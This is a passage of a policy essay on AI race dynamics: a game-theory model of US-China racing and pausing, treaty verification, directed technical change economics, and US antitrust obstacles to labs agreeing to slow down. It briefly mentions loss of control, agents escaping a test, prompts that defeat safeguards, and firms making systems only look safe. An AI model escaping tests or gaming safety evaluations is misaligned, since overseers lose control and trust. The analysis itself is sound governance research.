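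Such ties are a reason to check the argument, though they don't refute it. A break-up could separate researchers and computing power that work better together. But in his 2021 order on competition, President Biden argued that America would do better against foreign rivals with more competing firms than with domestic monopolies. And in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a government program for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Fear of China can thus be used to justify big companies, many small ones or a single state project, so it gives little reason to prefer the present market structure.

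The US government has not always treated its lead over China in AI as its first priority. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing H200 sales to China under certain conditions, before the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again on 16 November 2026. An official who accepts more danger at home to keep that lead should explain why it was acceptable to sell chips to China.

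### How belief in a race can start one

In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They warned that the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners, make cooperation harder and help bring about a real race. Talk that helps bring about the race it describes is performativity between states. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which each country invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and each takes the other's response as proof that it was right.

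The "missile gap" is a well-known case of a government overestimating a rival. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet sites, the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the next six years. The Soviet Union also built rapidly, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

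The false estimate was not the only cause of the build-up. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the estimate by boasting about Soviet missiles, and both countries had reasons to arm whatever the numbers were. Still, the case shows that a government can correct its estimate of a rival and continue the build-up. It also shows the value of being able to count a rival's weapons. Satellites could detect launchers, but they can't detect how capable an AI model is or what a lab plans to train next.

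### A model of two rival states

Game theory can show when a state would do better to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

- the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead
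- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes a lead a less reliable guide to who will win

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs both sides *C*. A state that pauses and still wins causes no disaster. If *s* is the probability that the winner's AI is safe (0.85 for a state that races, 1 for one that pauses), a state's expected payoff is

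chance of winning × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own))*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*(rival)(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival))*C*]

If two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent and can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That is less than 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6, so two states that fear losing control this much can both pause if they trust each other.

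Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", they face a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, their formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
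| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues don't discuss export controls, but effective controls would widen the gap. Suppose both governments put *C* at 4. Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 then helps, because both sides pause, where before this depended on trust. If they put *C* at 3, the same change makes the leader pause and the laggard race. The chance of disaster is then about 6 percent, which is lower than the 15 percent if both race but higher than the zero they could have reached through trust. Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when America has a large lead therefore holds in this model only if China is frightened enough of losing control.

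In the model, a treaty could make a mutual pause easier by sharing the gains. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can both pause once *C* exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. In the Trust situation, inspections could also help, as in any stag hunt.

The model's definition of pausing is generous. A pause removes all danger, and one state still wins in the end, so it resembles careful development more than a lasting ban. The evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is also weak. Roussel and colleagues cite American opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump later rescinded. Neither is much evidence of what the Chinese government fears. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the mathematics.

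### Checking an agreement

An inspection scheme can work without catching every violation immediately. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to break an AI agreement, where keeping it is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning the resulting race safely is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If inspectors catch violations quickly enough that the cheater has only a 50 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that chance to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.44, which is more. With these numbers, inspection deters cheating only if it keeps the cheater's chance of winning below 62.5 percent.

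In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of a common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a registered site, where monitors could check how they used it. The parties would also track new chips from the factory, share intelligence and demand inspections of suspicious sites.

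The limit on clusters is low so that someone hiding a small cluster could not do much with it. Sixteen H100s at typical efficiency would take about five years to reach the training limit. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same cluster could do equivalent work in under seven months. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. This ban is harder to verify because a few people can do some of the research on paper. Scher and his co-authors accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

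The two governments have agreed to much more modest steps so far. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. None of these steps limits what either country may build. In the same week as the Shenzhen agreement, China threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s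 best option to contain chip row*.

Rendall and colleagues propose a form of cooperation that needs no inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet weapon or an accidental launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so either government could publish what it learns about alignment without waiting for the other. But some alignment research also makes models more useful, and a government that fears falling behind may want to keep that part secret.

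## Directed technical change and the claim that AI's path is a policy choice

The argument over China is mostly about how fast AI should advance. Some economists ask about the kinds of AI that companies will build. They draw on the theory of directed technical change, in which prices, market size and government policy strongly influence which technologies people invent. The theory supports the critics' claim that people could arrange AI development differently, and it gives a rough idea of how strong a policy would have to be to change its course.

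### How inventors choose a direction

The general model comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. In a simple version, inventors can design machines for either of two kinds of worker, such as graduates and non-graduates, and they choose whichever pays better. The price effect favors machines for the scarcer kind of worker, because the goods those workers make are expensive. The market size effect favors machines for the more abundant kind, because more people can use them. Together they give

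profit from direction 1 ÷ profit from direction 2 = (price ratio)^(1/*β*) × market ratio

The price ratio compares the prices of the goods that the two kinds of machine help make, and the market ratio compares the numbers of workers who can use each kind. Workers receive a share *β* of the goods' value, and the rest goes to machines. The smaller *β* is, the more strongly machine sales respond to the price of the goods.

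Suppose *β* is 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. Goods made with the first kind of machine sell for 0.9 times the price of goods made with the second, but twice as many workers can use the first kind. The relative profit is 0.9² × 2, or 1.62, so inventors will choose the first direction even though its goods are cheaper. To make the two equally attractive, a government would have to raise the returns to the second by 62 percent or take away 38 percent of the profits from the first. A 10 percent subsidy for the second would not change the inventors' choice, because the first would still pay 47 percent more.

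A government could also close the gap by buying enough of the second kind of machine to enlarge the market for it by 62 percent, if prices stayed the same.

The two effects usually oppose each other, because goods made by abundant workers tend to be cheap. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers replace one thing with another. If buyers switch easily, abundance lowers the price only slightly, and the market size effect is stronger.

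### Why a temporary policy can have a lasting effect

Inventors also build on earlier inventions. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) adds this to the model and applies it to climate change. In the model, researchers work on either clean or dirty technology, such as solar power or coal, and the profit ratio gains a third term that compares how advanced the two already are. If buyers can easily substitute one for the other, research goes to the technology that is ahead, which puts it further ahead, a pattern economists call path dependence. When dirty technology starts with a large enough lead and the government does nothing, all research goes to dirty technology until pollution damages the environment beyond recovery.

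A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Suppose dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean, and a year of research improves whichever one it targets by 10 percent. If the elasticity of substitution is 3, machines account for half the value of production, and both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, the model's formulas make relative profits equal to the relative level of the two technologies. Acting now then compares with waiting ten years as follows:

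| | Act now | Act in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Level of dirty technology relative to clean | 2 | 5.2 |
| Subsidy needed at the start | just over 100% | about 419% |
| Years before the subsidy can end | 8 | 18 |
| Years of clean research needed to match the output gain from one year of dirty research | 2 | 5 |

Once clean technology is ahead, the government can end the subsidy and researchers will keep working on clean technology. Research on the less advanced technology adds less to output at first, so growth slows until that technology catches up. This slowdown, shown in the last row, counts against Schneier and Sanders's hope that AI can be steered without being slowed.

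A temporary subsidy can prevent environmental disaster only if clean and dirty technology are close substitutes and the environment starts in good enough shape to survive the transition. If the technologies are weaker substitutes, the subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing because better clean technology makes the whole economy richer. In that case, only permanent regulation will prevent disaster. If the economy needs to use the two technologies together, it can avoid disaster only by giving up long-run growth.

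It therefore matters whether safer and more dangerous kinds of AI are close substitutes, and the answer probably varies. A hospital could buy a system that advises a doctor instead of one that prescribes drugs on its own. But better methods of controlling AI agents may make customers willing to give those agents more power, so that safety research increases demand for the dangerous product. A few years of subsidy might be enough to move hospitals to the advisory system, whereas powerful agents would need lasting limits.

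Acemoglu and colleagues considered what would happen if scientists ignored profit and chose randomly between the two technologies. Disaster would arrive later, but a temporary subsidy could no longer prevent it. Research that follows profit closely can therefore lead to disaster sooner, but it is also easier for policy to redirect.

They recommend combining a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes later technology. Using the tax alone for both purposes would mean setting it needlessly high. For AI, a comparable pair might be liability for harm caused by current models and public funding for safer designs.

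### Evidence from air conditioners and cars

American air conditioners offer a simple test of the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, which found that inventors made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices jumped. People still wanted cool rooms, but the most profitable way to meet that demand had changed. David Popp later found that energy prices also affected the number of patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994.

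Such national figures can mislead, because something else may have changed at the same time as energy prices. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ran a better test in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016). They collected carmakers' patents from 80 countries over several decades, and counted those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Because carmakers sell in different countries, a rise in one country's fuel tax affects some much more than others. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

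The study also found path dependence. Firms with a history of clean inventions tended to produce more of them, as did firms surrounded by clean research at other companies. A history of dirty inventions has the same kind of effect, so a government trying to redirect research has better prospects if it acts early.

The evidence is good for cars, but AI has no equivalent of the fuel price. A litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon, and patent examiners can tell battery technology from engine technology. Dangerous AI has no similar unit that an official could tax. Computing power is easy to measure, but making it expensive would encourage developers to find algorithms that need less of it, much as expensive oil encouraged efficient air conditioners. Those algorithms would save electricity, but they would also make dangerous systems easier to build in secret.

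### Which kinds of AI help workers

Economists have applied the theory to AI mainly out of concern for jobs. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson used a thousand years of history to argue that better technology does not automatically make most people better off. In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, factory owners grew rich while workers' wages barely rose. Wages grew later, when newer technology created more jobs and workers gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that a society's choice of technology depends on who has the power to choose, and they feared that a few AI companies had too much of that power.

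Those two economists and a colleague have since become more specific. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a job that paid a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024:

- One guides an untrained person through every repair. Airlines save money, but they no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise.
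- Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. They do better work, although veterans may face more competition from novices.
- A third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers take few jobs from others.

On this account, only tools of the third kind, which create new tasks, are clearly good for workers. Companies don't build more of them partly because of who gets the profits. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year, of which skilled workers receive $40 million and shareholders $60 million. Replacing those workers with software might lower the total to $95 million but cut the workers' share to $20 million. Shareholders would gain $15 million even though the business as a whole became less productive.

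Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Companies that already sell automation software know how to make and market it, and start-ups often build whatever the dominant companies are likely to buy. The AI field also treats machines that outperform people at everything as its highest goal. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation, and that they rely on anecdotes to judge the balance between automation and pro-worker AI. Their claim that the market builds too little pro-worker AI is plausible, though they have not yet measured the shortfall.

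Of their nine policy proposals, the most practical is to use the government's power as a customer. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programs paid 43 percent of it. Those programs could pay nurses to take on more treatment with the help of AI. A 2009 law used similar leverage by rewarding American hospitals that used electronic health records and penalizing those that did not. Within a decade, the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. Public money can thus spread a technology quickly, but officials may still pick a bad one.

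Another proposal is to tax labor and software more equally. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year before tax and software that does the same job costs $65,000. With a 25 percent tax on wages and a 5 percent tax on software, the totals would be $75,000 and $68,250, so the employer would choose the software even though it uses more of society's resources. If both taxes were 15 percent, the worker would be cheaper. These rates are invented, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that American law does tax labor more heavily than software.

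### When steering stops being worthwhile

Much of the case for pro-worker AI depends on machines remaining unreliable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out that a tool that replaces an expert has to be almost flawless, whereas one that advises an expert can be useful despite its mistakes. The advantage of keeping an expert shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes. They think AGI is distant and that it is foolish to plan as if it were certain to arrive. That is a fair warning against relying entirely on one forecast, but it leaves open what to do if AGI comes soon.

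In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that whether an innovation raises the demand for labor depends on how well the technology works alongside people, how much of the product's cost consists of wages, and how poor the affected workers are. Steering is more valuable where the social safety net works badly. As technology makes labor less valuable, steering helps more at first, but past a certain threshold it helps less and less, and governments do better to redistribute income. Any remaining steering then aims more at people's well-being than at their productivity at work.

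How long the policy can work therefore depends on how technology develops. In slides from an earlier stage of the project, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) urged economists not to be fatalistic, because progress is "not exogenous but (for now, at least) driven by human decisions." The qualification in brackets matters because, if AI systems come to decide which research to pursue, changing what human inventors earn will no longer be enough to redirect it.

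Society can also choose how fast to adopt a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. In their model, slow adoption gives society time to learn how dangerous the technology is before too many industries depend on it. They also found that if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

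For example, suppose that using a system in every hospital would bring benefits of 10 this year, with a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that costs 100. The expected result is a loss of 10, so it would be worth waiting a year to try the system in less sensitive settings first. But if the company pays only a quarter of any damage, it expects a gain of 5 and will deploy the system anyway. A rule that kept the system out of hospitals until the trial ended could prevent this without reducing competition, because it would bind every supplier equally.

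### Choosing which inventions come first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed a similar idea called differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For instance, vaccines should come before engineered viruses, and methods of controlling AI should come before the systems that would need controlling. So at least one central strand of AI safety thought has treated the order of inventions as a choice for over twenty years.

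Acemoglu and his co-authors ask whether an AI tool raises the value of human skills, while Bostrom asks whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely, so a tool can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Software that helps a biologist design new proteins might make her expertise more valuable but also help someone make a weapon. A system that checks computer code for security flaws might put programmers out of work but make everyone safer.

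Bostrom also conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. On that view, policy can change the order in which technologies are invented but can't prevent an important one from eventually being invented. The climate model gives more reason for hope, because in it dirty technology stops improving once researchers lose interest.

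AI safety could learn most from the economists about how to change the order. Charities can pay for alignment research, and researchers can choose to work on it, but neither alters what a company earns by making its models more capable. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, and a law forbids its sale until the developer shows that it can control the model. Research that brings approval a month earlier would be worth over $800 million to the company. Its rivals would have the same incentive, so competition would push companies to fund safety research.

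Such a law would work only if the regulator could tell good evidence of control from bad. Otherwise companies would compete to look safe, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to look clean in emissions tests, and the research they paid for would improve the appearance of safety.

### What the theory leaves as it is

The theory of directed technical change assumes that firms seek profit, and the policies it recommends change which technologies are profitable. These policies redirect competition without ending it. Carmakers that turned to electric cars, for example, still competed for customers.

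Redirecting competition may be enough to address concerns about jobs, which are about what companies build, but it helps less with dangers that come from haste. Two companies racing to sell the first AI tutor for schools may skimp on testing just as two companies racing to automate office work would. Redirecting a race makes it safer only if the new products are safe even when companies rush to build them, or if the companies are competing to provide safety.

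The theory also depends on companies being motivated by profit. If the leaders of an AI company want to build AGI because they consider it the greatest achievement in history, a 62 percent bonus for building something else may not tempt them, though it may still tempt the investors who fund them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson blame part of the problem on this kind of ideology, and concede that as economists they have little to say about changing it. Their nine policies are therefore better suited to the part of the problem that comes from incentives.

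### Whether a government could choose well

A common objection is that officials are bad at picking technologies. One of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's own examples gives it some support. They can only tentatively call an AI search tool for patent examiners pro-worker. The tool makes examiners' expertise more valuable if it lets them compare inventions in greater depth, but it may only save labor if it just speeds up the old work. If three experts can't be sure about a tool already in use, an official deciding what to fund in advance will often be wrong.

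Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest offering prizes for results instead of contracts that specify a design, so that many teams can try different methods. This helps when officials know what they want but not how to get it. It also means paying for failures. China's industrial policy produces world-class companies through fierce competition among subsidized firms, most of which eventually fail, and they doubt that American politics would tolerate that.

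The objection is weakest against removing a bias that policy has already created. A legislature that taxes wages more heavily than software influences the direction of technology, intentionally or not, and it can remove that bias without predicting which inventions will succeed.

A harder problem is that one AI model can serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare an assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the coaching tool for surveillance. A subsidy for the technology would pay for both uses, so the policy has to apply to the use, through labor law or the terms of a public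 contract.

Public support for good uses of AI can also make AI safety harder by intensifying the race to build the best general model, unless something else restrains that race. Suppose such a model earns its developer $100 billion from automation and $20 billion from tools that assist workers such as nurses. If public purchases double the earnings from these tools, the reward for finishing first rises from $120 billion to $140 billion. To keep the reward at $120 billion, the government would also have to cut the returns to automation by $20 billion.

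Opponents of steering also say that restricted work will move abroad. This is more likely when a policy applies where a product is made than when it applies where people use it. A carmaker can't escape a country's fuel tax by moving its factory, because drivers pay the tax. Similarly, an American rule about which AI systems hospitals may use would apply to a Chinese supplier as much as to a Californian one. A rule about training models is easier to avoid, since a company can train them in another country.

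When one country steers technology in a good direction, others can also follow. In a two-country version of the climate model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, although cooperation would be better. Poorer countries could, for example, adopt clean technology once the North has made it cheap. Chinese developers who distill American models may likewise take over some of their design choices. But they can also remove safeguards they dislike, whereas a country that buys cheap solar panels has no reason to undo what makes them clean. None of these incentives affects military programs, because generals do not choose autonomous weapons for profit.

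## Agreements among competitors to slow down, and antitrust law

Redirecting invention does little to stop developers from rushing, but they could agree to slow down together. In the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so it requires some of the competition that worries safety writers.

### What an agreement has to change

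In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two firms get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Asking the firms to be careful does not change these payoffs. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

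A promise to pause is useful only if it is clear what would break it. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed some of these details in a scheme where testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

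Each firm must also be able to find out whether the others are complying. Suppose two firms face the same choice every month, the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, and a firm that catches its rival cheating races from then on. A cheater gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out, and loses 2 points a month afterwards. Cheating leaves a firm better off only if it stays hidden for more than ten months. If the monthly chance of the contest ending is 30 percent, that threshold falls to three months. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster when firms believe the contest will end soon.

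Penalties can make up for weak inspection. In a single round a cheater gains 1 point, so if inspectors catch one cheat in four, a fine of more than 4 points makes cheating a loss on average. But American courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so developers could not count on a judge to enforce the fine.

### Early proposals

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safe enough to help, and the charter set no penalty for breaking the promise.

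Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper said that AI developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain from joint restraint and lose from a joint race. It also helps if a firm that holds back alone loses little and a firm that races alone gains little, which means raising the 0 and lowering the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned that competition law could get in the way of cooperation meant to make AI safer, and suggested ways to reduce the conflict.

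The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked Washington to help create the option of an international slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to stop now. A company can't create that option alone, because it can't inspect foreign rivals or authorize its own agreement with domestic ones. In September, Amodei took up the letter's phrase and proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.

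### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. An analysis of pacing agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight describes the two ways judges decide what is unreasonable. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering justifications.

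An agreement to train fewer models, or to release them later, takes the form of a restriction on output. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of it, because developers would have a motive to sign even if their models were perfectly safe. Suppose three developers each train a new flagship model every 12 months at a cost of $10 billion. If they agree to take 18 months instead, each saves about $3.3 billion a year and none falls behind the others, while their customers wait longer for better products.

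Safety is also not a reliable defense under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had passed the Act because it believed competition produces better results, so an industry could not escape the Act by arguing that competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, in which plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

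The legal risk depends on how developers arrange a pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Any developer can carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still restricts another's output | Developers can refuse to sign |
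| Developers sign a pact with one another | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se | Developers can refuse to sign |
| A statute orders pauses at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Felstead observes that commitment, notification, inspection and penalties make a pact effective, but that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague understanding is harder to prove in court, but its vagueness also gives a developer little assurance that its rivals have slowed.

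### What existing exceptions cover

Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984. The Act requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. Two developers could use the Act to set up a joint laboratory for alignment research. But the Act would not protect a promise to slow their own separate work, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

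In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, issued a statement saying companies could properly share technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as a malware signature or a defense against the malware. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq notes that the statement concerned this kind of information, as opposed to prices, output or strategic plans. By analogy, a developer could probably warn its rivals that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard. The release date of its next model and the amount of computing power it will use for training are much closer to the information the agencies excluded.

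The statement also only describes how the agencies intend to use their powers. It does not bind judges, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and had not replaced them when the newsletter AI Central described the gap in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Sharing security information can also raise antitrust questions if it excludes other companies. AI Central gives the example of Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic let members use an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Members got a tool that outsiders could not buy, and an article in the journal ProMarket argued that this might violate section 1.

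### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, said those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development.

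Current and former antitrust officials were mostly hostile to the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to the Indian Express. He thought they wanted barriers against challengers. Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden, argued that existing law covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that the law does not forbid legitimate collaboration on safety. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

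Lehane and Kanter were talking about safety work, such as joint testing and warnings about threats. They are probably right that much of it is already lawful, but that doesn't show that rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI. Kanter's remark that firms need not coordinate to make a safe product is true when each firm can fix its own product, but the case for pacing is that a firm that takes the time to do so may lose to one that doesn't. The companies may also have wanted more than Amodei's word "narrow" suggests. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

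Khan's alternative would also change the payoffs. If courts make each developer pay for the harm it causes, caution becomes more profitable without any agreement among rivals. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 trillion, so liability gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

A lawsuit soon showed why reassurance from officials might not be enough. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relied on the companies' public remarks, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, the consumers must prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea from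 several executives may not amount to one. The suit could still make lawyers at all four companies more cautious about future talks on slowing down.

### The Banks and Schiff carve-out

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year.

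At the beginning of December 2026 the carve-out was not law, and Congress could still change or drop it. The House had passed its version of the defense bill, but in July the Senate did not get enough votes to begin debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add controls on chip exports to the final text. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it.

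Even if the exemption passes, it will cover only a small part of what Amodei wants. Under the terms described, it would let OpenAI tell Anthropic that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, but it would not cover a subsequent agreement between the two companies to delay their next models.

### A rule that safety proposals try to change

Safety writers have identified antitrust law as one of the rules that sustain competition between AI companies, and have proposed changing it since at least 2021. On this subject, then, it is hard to accuse AI safety thought of treating competition as a natural fact. Some of the people who most want to restructure the industry defend the law as it is. Khan and Kanter both tried to limit the power of large technology companies while in office. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption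 "a ruse", though it also suggests how to structure safety talks.

Both sides treat competition as a product of law rather than a natural fact, but they disagree about whether the duty to compete makes the public safer. These critics think that companies freed from the duty would use that freedom for their own benefit. A waiver would also leave investors' demands and the companies' ownership as they are, so a critic could fairly call it a small change.

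### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out newcomers. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious capture. He argued, as quoted in Ya Libnan, that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July 2026, but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up that makes $500 million a year.

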